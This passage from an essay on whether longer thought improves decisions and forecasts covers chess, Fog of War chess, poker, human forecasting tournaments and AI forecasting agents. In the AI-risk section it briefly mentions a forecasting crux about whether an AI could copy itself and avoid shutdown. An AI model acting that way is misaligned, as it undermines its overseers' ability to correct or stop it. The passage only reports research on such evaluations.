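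As in the theory of optimal stopping, the slow decisions tend to be the hard ones, so the players' slow moves could be worse than their quick ones even if moving sooner would not have helped. Suppose a grandmaster finds the best move in easy positions 80% of the time after ten seconds and 85% after two minutes, and in hard positions 30% after ten seconds and 45% after two minutes. She sensibly spends ten seconds on the easy positions and two minutes on the hard ones. Her quick moves are then right 80% of the time and her slow moves 45%, although more time improves her play in both kinds of position.

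The adjustments for difficulty cannot fully remove this problem, because they are based on what is hard for an engine. Stockfish can quickly solve a position that baffles a person, and a grandmaster may recognise at a glance one that takes an engine billions of steps. Sunde and colleagues suggest that slow moves are the ones players find difficult, and they note that thinking times were not randomly assigned.

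The study also found that slow moves looked worst in the most complex positions. An earlier version, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that thinking helps least in those positions. When the researchers measured how bad a move was in pawns, instead of just whether it was the best one, the interactions between time and difficulty changed sign.

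Chess players tend to spend longer on harder moves, which can make extra thinking time look harmful. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) analysed millions of moves from amateur games on the website Lichess. In a simple comparison of fast and slow moves, each extra second was associated with a worse move, by 0.04 of a pawn in three-minute games and 0.02 in five-minute games. Howard then compared the same players at the same stage of the game under the two time limits. In five-minute games, they spent an average of 1.7 seconds more per move, and their moves were better by about 0.03 of a pawn for each extra second. If those gains add up, they come to around two pawns over a 40-move game.

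This comparison also has weaknesses, since players choose which clock to use and their opponents get the extra time too. But it varies thinking time through the clock, whereas in the simple comparison thinking time depends on how difficult the position is.

Players seem to recognise when more thought will help. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, had Stockfish choose a move in each position after looking one step ahead and after looking 15 steps ahead, and measured how much the second choice improved the player's chance of winning. In one position, the shallow search takes a pawn with the queen. The deeper search avoids this move because it lets the opponent sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. In another position, both searches choose the same move, so more thinking adds nothing.

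Across more than 12 million chess games, players took longer over positions where deeper search helped more. When the benefit of deeper search rose from zero to 40 percentage points, the average time per move rose by about 0.7 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their thinking time more to match the benefit.

A player can think too long even when the extra thought improves the move. Howard estimated how much an extra second helped the current move and how much not having that second hurt later in the game, and found that weaker players spent too long on their moves, especially when they were short of time. Lichess beeps when a player's clock runs low. After the beep, players moved faster and made bigger mistakes, but their chances of winning went up.

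### Chess in the fog

In Fog of War chess, each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. If something blocks a pawn, the player learns that the pawn cannot advance but not what is in the way. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the enemy king, sometimes because the opponent did not see the threat.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, the first program to play Fog of War chess better than any human. It won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked player. After every move, it updates a complete list of the positions that fit what it has seen, usually up to a million. That is too many to analyse, so it picks a few hundred at random and builds a tree of possible continuations from them and from its earlier calculations.

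Obscuro then looks for an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do much better by changing its own. This leads it to choose moves that work across many possible positions, since a move that is strong with the enemy queen on one square may lose at once if she is on another. It must also account for what the opponent can see. The program extends the search tree along plausible moves for either side, recalculates the equilibrium, and repeats until time runs out. It sometimes chooses at random among up to three good moves, because an opponent could exploit predictable play.

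Thinking cannot reveal where an opponent's hidden queen is, but it can help a player choose moves that might. Moving a knight forward, for example, may reveal several new squares. The number of possible positions can grow from hundreds to millions and shrink back within a few moves, so good players spend part of their thinking time deciding what to look at next.

Zhang and Sandholm played versions of Obscuro against each other in matches of 10,000 games, always giving one side twice as much time as the other. The last column converts the scores to Elo with the formula above.

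| Time per move | Score of the side with more time | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 s against 1/16 s | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 s against 1/8 s | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 s against 1/4 s | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 s against 1/2 s | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 s against 1 s | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 s against 2 s | 52.3% | 16 |
| 8 s against 4 s | 52.4% | 17 |
| 16 s against 8 s | 52.3% | 16 |

Each row has a margin of error of about six points, so the fall from around 45 to 16 is real, but the last three rows are indistinguishable. Altogether, 256 times as much thinking added about 240 points.

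As in ordinary chess, better knowledge of how to evaluate positions helped as much as a large increase in thinking time. Obscuro evaluates the positions at the ends of its search tree with the evaluation function from Stockfish 14. Against a version with a crude function that counted only pieces and visible squares, the original program scored 81.9%, equivalent to an advantage of about 262 rating points. That is slightly more than the gain from thinking 256 times as long.

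Obscuro's gain of 16 points per doubling is not comparable with the 41 points of Braun's program, so the difference does not show that hidden information makes thinking less valuable. Obscuro played copies of itself, while Braun's program played Stockfish and got its ratings from someone else's calibration. For both programs, the gain from each doubling also shrinks as thinking increases, so it depends on the starting point, and there is no way to match a sixteenth of a second of Obscuro's time to a particular number of searches by Braun's program.

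Luck also makes a given improvement in play look smaller on the Elo scale. A Fog of War player can choose the best available move and still run into a piece they had no way of seeing. Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a player using a perfect equilibrium strategy would occasionally lose to one who moved at random.

Some of the flattening may come from Obscuro's design. However long it runs, it starts from a sample of at most a few hundred of the possible positions, and it evaluates each outcome with a Stockfish function that assumes both players can see the whole board. A better algorithm might gain more from the later seconds. Isolating the effect of the fog would require running one program on the same hardware, against the same kinds of opponent, with the fog on and off. In the existing matches, more thinking time kept improving play when much of the board was invisible, with diminishing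 returns that Zhang and Sandholm describe as in line with those in ordinary chess.

### Choosing well without knowing the card

In poker, thinking can improve a decision without improving a prediction. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five others on the table. Suppose a player has two hearts, two of the four cards on the table are also hearts, and one more card is to come. A fifth heart would give her a flush. Assume she wins with a flush and loses otherwise. After her opponent's bet, the pot holds $100, and she must pay $20 to stay in.

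She can see six cards, which leaves 46, and nine of those are hearts. Ignoring any later betting, the average value of calling is

(9/46) × $100 − (37/46) × $20 ≈ $3.48.

She should call. If staying in cost $30 instead, calling would lose her $4.57 on average, so she should fold. A beginner who has not learned to do this calculation could gain a lot from a minute's thought, which can turn a bad decision into a good one.

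Once she has counted the hearts, the minute would not improve her forecast of the next card. The probability of a heart is 9/46, or 19.6%, and the forecast's expected Brier score is 0.157 however long she thinks. When she correctly calls for $20, she still loses the hand four times out of five. Anyone who judged her by a few hands would probably conclude that her thinking had been useless.

Most of the difficulty in poker comes from the other player. Suppose she calls and the last card is not a heart. The pot is now $120, and she could still win it if she bets $60 and her opponent folds. If she never bluffed, he could safely fold his weak hands whenever she bet, and if she always bluffed, he could call and take her money. When exactly a quarter of her $60 bets are bluffs, calling with a hand that beats only a bluff breaks even, because he wins $180 a quarter of the time and loses $60 the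 rest of the time. He then cannot exploit her by calling more or less often.

A strong poker program has to find frequencies like this for every hand either player might hold, without knowing which hand the opponent has. Zhang and Sandholm say that solving the rest of the hand during play, instead of relying only on a strategy worked out beforehand, was key to superhuman performance at no-limit Texas hold'em. This is a qualitative judgement about programs such as Libratus and Pluribus, with no estimate of how much each extra second of search improved play.

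Search was practical in poker partly because the hidden part of the game is small. Two players can hold only about 1.6 million combinations of private cards, which a computer can easily keep in memory. In Fog of War chess, a program that reasoned fully about what each side knows about the other's knowledge might have to consider as many as 10¹⁸ positions. Obscuro avoids the problem by ignoring positions that matter only at the higher levels of "I know that you know". This could discard something important, but it works well in practice.

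Programs can do well in games with hidden information without searching during play. Strong programs for StarCraft II, Dota 2 and the board game Stratego relied on learning alone. Zhang and Sandholm attribute this largely to the lack of search methods that could handle games of that size. These programs did almost all of their computation in training, before the match began.

### The advantages of a known world

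In all of these games, a player can work out exactly what the rules allow after an imagined move. Braun's program could examine 100,000 imagined positions per move, all of them possible under the rules. Some pieces are hidden from Obscuro, but its list of possible positions is certain to include the true one. The poker player can count the 46 unseen cards. More thinking time therefore lets a player consider more of a known set of possibilities, or consider them more carefully.

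The factory manager has no such list. Her part may be late because of a strike, a software failure, or something she has never thought of, and she can't tell from her files how many ways a delivery can go wrong. If she misunderstands how the supplier works, another hour of thinking may only add detail to the mistake. A forecaster thinking about the Frontier Act also has to guess what each member of Congress wants, whereas a chess player can assume the opponent wants to win.

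Elo ratings measure success against opponents, so players can keep raising their rating by making slightly better choices than the other side while remaining just as uncertain about the next card. The chess and Fog of War results are therefore good evidence that longer thought can improve choices under uncertainty, but poor evidence that it makes predictions more accurate.

Games also offer far more practice than most real problems. Braun's network learned to make its initial judgments from 3.25 million complete games, each with a known result or, if it ran too long, a search-based estimate. Someone forecasting a bill has far fewer past cases to learn from, and no two are alike.

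## Do human forecasters who think longer predict better?

Forecasting tournaments make it possible to compare forecasters, because many people answer the same questions and the organisers score everyone by the same rule. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US intelligence research agency, paid for a large tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. University teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test or a downgrade of Greek government debt. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of online volunteers and combined their forecasts.

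The volunteers could look up anything they liked and change a forecast until the question closed, often months later, so they could use extra time to reason, judge again, search or wait for events. Having more information did not guarantee better forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts by 25% to 30%, although the analysts had access to classified information. The project gave more weight to its best forecasters, so the classified information may still have helped the analysts, but not enough to make up for whatever the project did better.

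### Time spent on a question

The most direct evidence on thinking time comes from the tournament's first two years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examines forecasts of 199 events by 743 volunteers. Their average Brier score was 0.30 on the scale from 0 to 2. Someone who gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53.

Forecasters who spent longer on questions tended to make smaller errors. The correlation between a person's average deliberation time and their Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, was −0.30 (lower scores are better). The correlation between the score and updating, measured as the average number of forecasts a person made per question, was −0.49. The squared correlations imply that deliberation time is associated with about 9% of the variation in accuracy and updating with about 24%.

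Mellers and colleagues then put updating and time into one regression, along with intelligence, open-mindedness, political knowledge, training, teamwork and the number of questions attempted. The coefficient was −0.45 for updating but only −0.13 for time. So a forecaster who was a standard deviation slower than another, but alike on all the other measures, would be about an eighth of a standard deviation more accurate.

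Even this small difference may not be an effect of thinking. The researchers did not assign some forecasters to think for longer than others. They measured time only in the second year, by recording how long people viewed a question before forecasting, which mixes reading with reasoning. People in teams took longer, but they also shared news articles and criticised each other's arguments. Careful people may take their time over everything and forecast well for other reasons. Volunteers who spent longer on a test of abstract puzzles also tended to be better forecasters, though the correlation was only −0.12.

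The paper is also unclear about how much time forecasters spent. Its text gives the average as 3.60 minutes, while a table gives it as 3.6 seconds. Both figures come after a logarithmic transformation. If 3.6 is the natural logarithm of a number of seconds, the typical time was about 37 seconds. Either way, the times were too short to show much about the value of another hour.

One result better supports thinking longer. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, frequent updaters no longer had an advantage, but the other associations, including the one between time and accuracy, stayed strong. The slower forecasters were therefore better from the start, before later events could help them, though they may still have read more before answering.

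Mellers and colleagues averaged each person's times and scores over many questions, so their comparison avoids the problem that made slow chess moves look bad. But they were comparing different people, who differ in many ways besides speed.

### What happens when forecasters come back

Updating was the stronger predictor, and *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined why. Its main sample was 515 people who worked alone on up to 481 questions over the four years. They averaged only two forecasts per question, an initial forecast and one update, and the average update moved the probability by 20 percentage points.

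With other updating habits held equal, a forecaster who made 2.8 forecasts per question would be expected to score 0.33 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, compared with 0.39 for one who made 1.1. The frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than other people's, so their whole advantage came from later forecasts. In the last forecasts on each question, update frequency was the best predictor of accuracy. Frequent updaters also logged in more often and clicked on more news links.

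This benefit seems to come much more from searching and waiting than from reasoning. Someone who made a forecast about the Frontier Act in September and never updated it would not have taken the midterm election results into account, however carefully they had thought it through.

Forecasters who often came back and entered the same number again did slightly worse than those who rarely did. With frequency and size of updates held equal, a forecaster who confirmed an earlier number 37% of the time would be expected to score 0.37, and one who did so 1% of the time 0.35 (lower is better). This is evidence against reconsidering a question being valuable in itself, but it is weak because some of these forecasters may have clicked without thinking.

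The size of people's updates is a better sign of good reasoning. Forecasters who made small updates were more accurate from their first forecast onwards. They scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning but clicked on no more news links than other forecasters. Small updates were a sign that the first forecast had been good and needed little correction. Other forecasters would not have improved by simply making smaller updates. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts with updates 30% smaller, the scores got up to 4% worse. Making the updates 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by only 0.3%.

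### Bias, information and noise

Correlations like these cannot show whether good forecasters know more or make better use of what they know. Satopää and colleagues built a model for the tournament data to try to separate the two, by dividing forecasting error into bias, noise and missing information.

Another case from their coin-toss example shows how the division works. Forecasters in the example give the probability that two tosses both land heads. The researcher tells one forecaster the results of two tosses, but she doesn't know that only one of them belongs to the game. She says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise.

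Her forecasts average 25%, which is right, so she has no bias. But they vary a lot, with a variance of 0.1875. Her information accounts for 0.0625 of this, the part that goes along with the outcome, which is the same amount as for someone who had seen one real toss and understood it correctly. The remaining 0.125 is noise. She is completely wrong in a quarter of the rounds, so her average Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.25. Someone who had seen nothing and said 25% every time would know less than she does but get a better score, 0.188.

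Researchers can't rerun an event such as the Syrian civil war to see how much a forecaster's answers vary, so the model uses many people and many questions. In the model, each event results from many signals, past and future, and happens if their sum is positive. Forecasters pick up some of the relevant signals (information) and some irrelevant ones (noise), and may lean too far one way (bias). The model also assumes that they are unaware of their bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

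The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some volunteers to training in probability and some to teams. It also selected the most accurate 2% each year, called them superforecasters, and let them work together. The table uses forecasts made 30 days before the outcome and shows how much each component reduced the expected Brier score of the comparison group.

| What changed | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise as a share of the gain |
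|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, for people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Superforecasters instead of ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |

Noise reduction was the largest component in every row. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce biases and had described superforecasters as people who notice subtle clues. They now think discipline may matter more than creativity.

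Noise can outweigh the benefit of having information about a question. About 19% of the events in this analysis brought a change from the status quo. Someone who knew that figure in advance and forecast 19% every time would have scored about 0.15, where lower is better. Volunteers working alone scored 0.21 without training and 0.19 with it, so they would have done better to ignore the real information they had about each question and always answer 19%. Trained teams scored 0.14 and superforecasters 0.08, so the information helped people who could use it consistently.

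None of this shows that more thinking *time* reduces noise. The training took about an hour and, according to Atanasov and colleagues, improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10% over a season with more than 100 questions. For someone who answered 100, that is 36 seconds of training per question. The training helped by teaching forecasters a better way to think, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Selection and teams changed who made the forecasts and whom they worked with.

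The model's "information" also covers more than finding facts. A forecaster who sees the significance of an article that everybody has read gains information in this sense, just like one who finds an article that everyone else missed. Training made people working alone less erratic but added almost no information, which means it did little to lead them to useful new facts or help them get more out of the old ones.

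The exact percentages should be read with some caution. The three components interact, because heavy noise can cancel the benefit of any amount of information. Satopää and colleagues therefore improve the components one at a time, in every possible order, and average the results. In their example, one forecaster knows nothing and says 0% or 100% at random, for an expected score of 0.5, and another is always right and scores 0. Their method attributes three-quarters of the difference to noise reduction. Yet if the first forecaster removed all the noise but learned nothing, the expected score would fall only to 0.25, closing half the difference.

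The model also underestimates how well forecasters did. For untrained individuals in the superforecaster comparison, its formula and estimates give an expected score of about 0.25, but their actual score was 0.19. The ranking of the components is probably more reliable than their sizes, especially since noise ranked first in every comparison.

Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for every day from 60 days before the outcome to the last day. The benefits of training, teamwork and selection all shrank as the outcome approached and the questions became easier. For teams, noise reduction made up nearly half the gain throughout, but the other sources of the gain changed. Two months before the outcome, teams did better partly because they were less biased. Closer to the outcome, as more news came in, their information advantage grew. The comparison between superforecasters and ordinary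 teams followed a similar pattern. So careful reasoning about base rates seems to help most when there is little news, and finding and sharing facts seems to become more useful as more news arrives.

About ten days before the outcome, however, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams because they were too quick to rule out a last-minute change. The researchers suspect that the superforecasters were competing for first place. Cutting a forecast from 5% to 0.5% usually brings a tiny gain and occasionally a large loss, which can be a sensible gamble for someone who wants to finish first.

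### Asking the same person twice

If noise is the main problem, averaging forecasts should be an easy remedy. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) applied the same model to methods for combining forecasts from the tournaments. They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and drew more information out of the group.

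One person can also average their own guesses by answering the same question twice. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for a second guess without warning. When the second guess came immediately, averaging the two reduced the squared error by about 6.5% compared with the first guess. When it came three weeks later, the reduction was about 16%, because the delay made the second guess less dependent on the first. The second guesses were less accurate than the first on their own, so people had evidently not looked up the answers in the meantime.

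Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a delayed second guess about a third as much. Most of a person's error stays the same from one attempt to the next.

A more deliberate second attempt may do better. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then told some of them to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new estimate. Averaging the two answers reduced this group's error by about 4%, but almost not at all for people who were just told to guess again. The improvement seems to have come from looking at the question differently rather than spending more time on it.

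These experiments come closest to holding the evidence fixed, but somebody already knew the answers to their questions. A forecast also has a minimum expected error that averaging cannot reduce. For the factory manager, a second independent judgment would improve the expected score by only 0.02, from 0.25 to 0.23. If her own second guess helped a tenth as much, her score would improve by 0.002, or less than 1%. Waiting three weeks before guessing again would raise the improvement to nearly 3%, but the part would have arrived or failed to arrive long before then.

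### Months of argument about AI risk

The questions in the Good Judgment Project had answers within months. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, has tried long deliberation on questions that may stay open for most of a century. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 exercise in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

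The experts thought AI was much more likely to cause human extinction this century than the superforecasters did, and four months of discussion did little to change that. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction.

Some of the short-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average or median-based probabilities the institute reports for the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

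| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on these four, but both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, and their accuracy over all the resolved questions was nearly identical. Individual forecasters in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts improved on a typical individual by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat the trend line either. On these questions, months of work by skilled people gave no visible advantage over extending the current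 trend.

The results do not show who is right about extinction, because people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was. The next batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

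Some readers thought the tournament's participants had not had enough chance to consider the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss it alongside a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone. They recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", near-term events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

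At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. By the end, the sceptics' median had risen to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The gap had narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell, but the debate was not necessarily the cause. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

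Perhaps the debate stalled because the evidence that would decide it does not exist yet. The participants' own cruxes, the questions whose answers could change their minds, support this. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. Yet learning the answer to that question would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

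To show what a strong crux looks like, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a participant whose initial forecast is 25%. The crux event has a 20% chance of happening. The forecast would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Learning whether it happens would improve the expected Brier score from 0.188 to 0.179. That is a small gain from one of the most useful facts anyone could expect to learn by 2030, and it suggests that nearly everything that matters about the question will happen after that.

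The other possibility is that the debate was poor. The researchers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This could reflect sensible use of other people's judgment or just loyalty. Scientists who work with their intellectual opponents often keep their views too, even though these projects can produce new data. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave complicated answers.

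There is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Participants put in many hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well. They also agreed on more than you would expect from their headline numbers. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed mostly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

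Missing evidence explains why 80 hours of thought could not settle the question, but it does not fully explain why the two groups ended so far apart. Two ideal reasoners with the same starting assumptions and the same evidence would give the same probability, however little they knew. These groups shared most of their evidence and finished more than a hundredfold apart, so at least one of them must have weighed it badly or started from a poor assumption. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. More discussion made these starting points clearer, but neither group had a record of similar enough past cases to show which to trust.

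Neither project had a comparison group that spent less time, so nobody knows how much the first five hours helped or whether the last fifty helped at all. Participants may also have improved their reasons or their forecasts on narrower questions while their headline probabilities did not change.

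## Do AI forecasters improve with more test-time compute?

A researcher can put the same question to an AI model a hundred times, allow it more computation on some attempts than on others, and have it start afresh each time. People remember the question and what they said before, so AI makes some comparisons possible that the human tournaments could not. (Professional forecasters were still ahead of AI in the Metaculus results that *AI forecasting in 2026* summarises.)

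*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to spend extra test-time compute. A model can write one longer chain of reasoning, write many complete answers and combine them, or develop several partial answers and drop the weaker ones along the way. A computer can often test a thousand attempts at a programming task and keep one that works, but nobody can test a forecast before the event. Extra attempts at a forecast therefore help only if combining them gives a better probability than a single attempt would.

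Many AI forecasters are agents that can search for and read articles before they answer, so a larger compute budget may let them gather more information as well as reason for longer.

### Replaying the past

The simplest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, so the model can't know the answers. But *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun et al., 2026) points out that results may take months and that nobody can repeat the test exactly, because the news keeps changing. Many researchers therefore use "pastcasting", in which the model forecasts events that have already happened while doing its research in a frozen snapshot of the internet (Epoch AI, *BTF-3*).

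Pastcasting works only if the model has no access to the answers, which its training data may contain. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of Chi and colleagues' questions correctly, but only 52.7% of those that opened after its training data ended. Chi and colleagues therefore compare models only on questions that opened after each model's cutoff.

Search engines can also leak information about the future, even when they filter by date. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a simulated date of 30 January 2026 that searched for the favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics, asking only for pages dated up to that day. Brave returned a page dated 9 January that named the medallists in the February race. Goel and colleagues switched to a news archive that stores each article as it stood when it was collected. Their agents have no web access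 and can open only articles published up to the simulated date. The model that ranks the search results finished training in mid-2025, so it could not use knowledge of later events to favour articles.

Some questions ask about events whose outcome was clear well in advance. Goel and colleagues discarded a question about which country's measles-free status a regional health agency would review in April 2026, alongside that of the United States. The agency named Mexico in January, but a careful reader could have worked out the answer in November 2025. Canada had just lost its status, and only the United States and Mexico were nearing the limit of 12 months of local transmission.

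Discarding such questions makes the test fairer, but it also removes the questions that a forecaster can answer by thinking harder about old news. FutureSim therefore probably understates how much that kind of thinking helps.

### GPT-5.5 at five levels of effort

FutureSim, released in May 2026, replays the three months from 24 December 2025 one day at a time. Goel and colleagues drew its 330 questions from Al Jazeera reports. One is who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. The agent has to think of the possible answers itself and can give probabilities to up to five. Each day it can search an archive of more than seven million articles and revise any of its forecasts. A forecast counts as accurate if the answer the agent rated most probable is correct.

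The best agent, GPT-5.5, reached about 25%. The questions are hard, partly because of how Goel and colleagues filtered them. For 229 of the 330, none of the top four models ended up ranking the right answer first.

GPT-5.5 has five effort settings, from "none" to "xhigh". Accuracy improved with effort up to "high", the second-highest, but no further at "xhigh". At "high" the agent also made far more tool calls than at the lower settings, so it saw more of the news.

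Probabilities also improved with effort. FutureSim scores them on a scale where 1 means complete confidence in the right answer, 0 means no forecast, and −1 means complete confidence in wrong answers. With effort set to "none", GPT-5.5 scored very badly, much worse than its accuracy would suggest. Overconfidence can cause such a gap. If two agents give the same single answer to each question and are right a quarter of the time, one that is always certain averages −0.5, while one that gives each answer a probability of 25% averages about 0.06. Goel and colleagues found that models use many of their reasoning tokens to choose a probability, which fits the idea that thinking helped GPT-5.5 judge how much it knew.

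They also ran the agent at "xhigh" under different conditions.

| What the agent could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Revise its forecasts daily, but with no articles after the first day | 17.9% |
| Revise its forecasts daily as news arrived | 24.8% |
| Answer each question afresh the day before it resolved, with one search on the question's title | about 16% |
| Answer each question afresh the day before it resolved, with as many searches as it wanted | 31.2% |

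The first two rows compare the agent with and without fresh news. It could revisit its forecasts daily in both cases, but with news it got about 23 more answers right out of 330. Without news, its probability score ended below zero because it kept getting more confident on the same evidence.

Asking about each question separately raised accuracy from 24.8% to 31.2%, nearly as large a gain as three months of news produced. New information doesn't explain the difference, because the agent that revised its forecasts daily could read the same articles by the day before each question resolved. But that agent was also handling hundreds of other questions and had already committed to earlier forecasts, and it failed to find or use much of the available information. The gain was in naming the right outcome, since the probability score hardly changed.

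The archive and the date were the same in the last two rows, but an agent that could read some results, think about them and search again was right about twice as often. This gain comes from thinking and searching together, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Effort settings also change how much a model searches

FutureSim is typical in this respect. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests agents on hard-to-find facts about the past. When it raised the effort setting of a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, from low to high, the average number of searches per question rose from about 2 to about 24. Over the same range of settings, a larger model in the same family improved from 24.9% to 42.9% accuracy. Some of that gain may come from extra searching, so the accuracy alone doesn't show that the model reasoned much better.

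Turning reasoning off doesn't solve the problem. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that agents without reasoning tend to take more steps instead, rereading a growing record of their work as they go. The paper also criticizes AI companies for not specifying what each effort level controls.

In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) varied effort on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With an ordinary search-and-think procedure, GPT-5.4 was markedly less accurate at low effort than at medium or high. The model could search freely, so this result has the same weakness as FutureSim's.

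Cao and colleagues also tested a more structured procedure, which was much less sensitive to effort. The agent first looks for a standard way to calculate a starting probability. For whether a share price will pass some level, this might be a formula that uses the current price and how much it usually moves. The agent then looks up those numbers, calculates the probability, and adjusts it for anything the formula leaves out. For example, a starting probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If a piece of news is twice as likely to appear when the event is coming than when it isn't, seeing that news doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%.

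Thinking before searching may reduce how many searches an agent needs. On 37 events, agents that chose a formula first made 11.7 searches on average, and their starting probabilities had a Brier score of 0.080 (on a 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better). Agents that searched before choosing a formula made 23.9 searches and scored 0.088. With so few events, the difference in accuracy could easily be luck, but the difference in searches is less likely to be. In a larger comparison on Polymarket questions, the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.127 with the structured procedure, while the full GPT-5.4 scored 0.134 with the ordinary one.

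### Is the limit research or judgment?

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, separate finding facts from judging them. They use Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 questions from October 2025 on topics such as regulation, court cases and diplomacy. In the main test, four agents did their own research in a frozen collection of web pages, about 10,000 per question. In the other test, the same models could not search and made forecasts from summaries that an earlier project had prepared while the questions were still open. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

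| Model | With its own research | With fixed summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the best forecaster when it did its own research, and its score was 0.022 worse when it didn't. Gemini beat Opus when both had the same summaries, so Opus's lead came from finding better evidence. The other three models did about as well with research they hadn't done themselves, which means that a model benefits from doing its own research only if it is good at searching.

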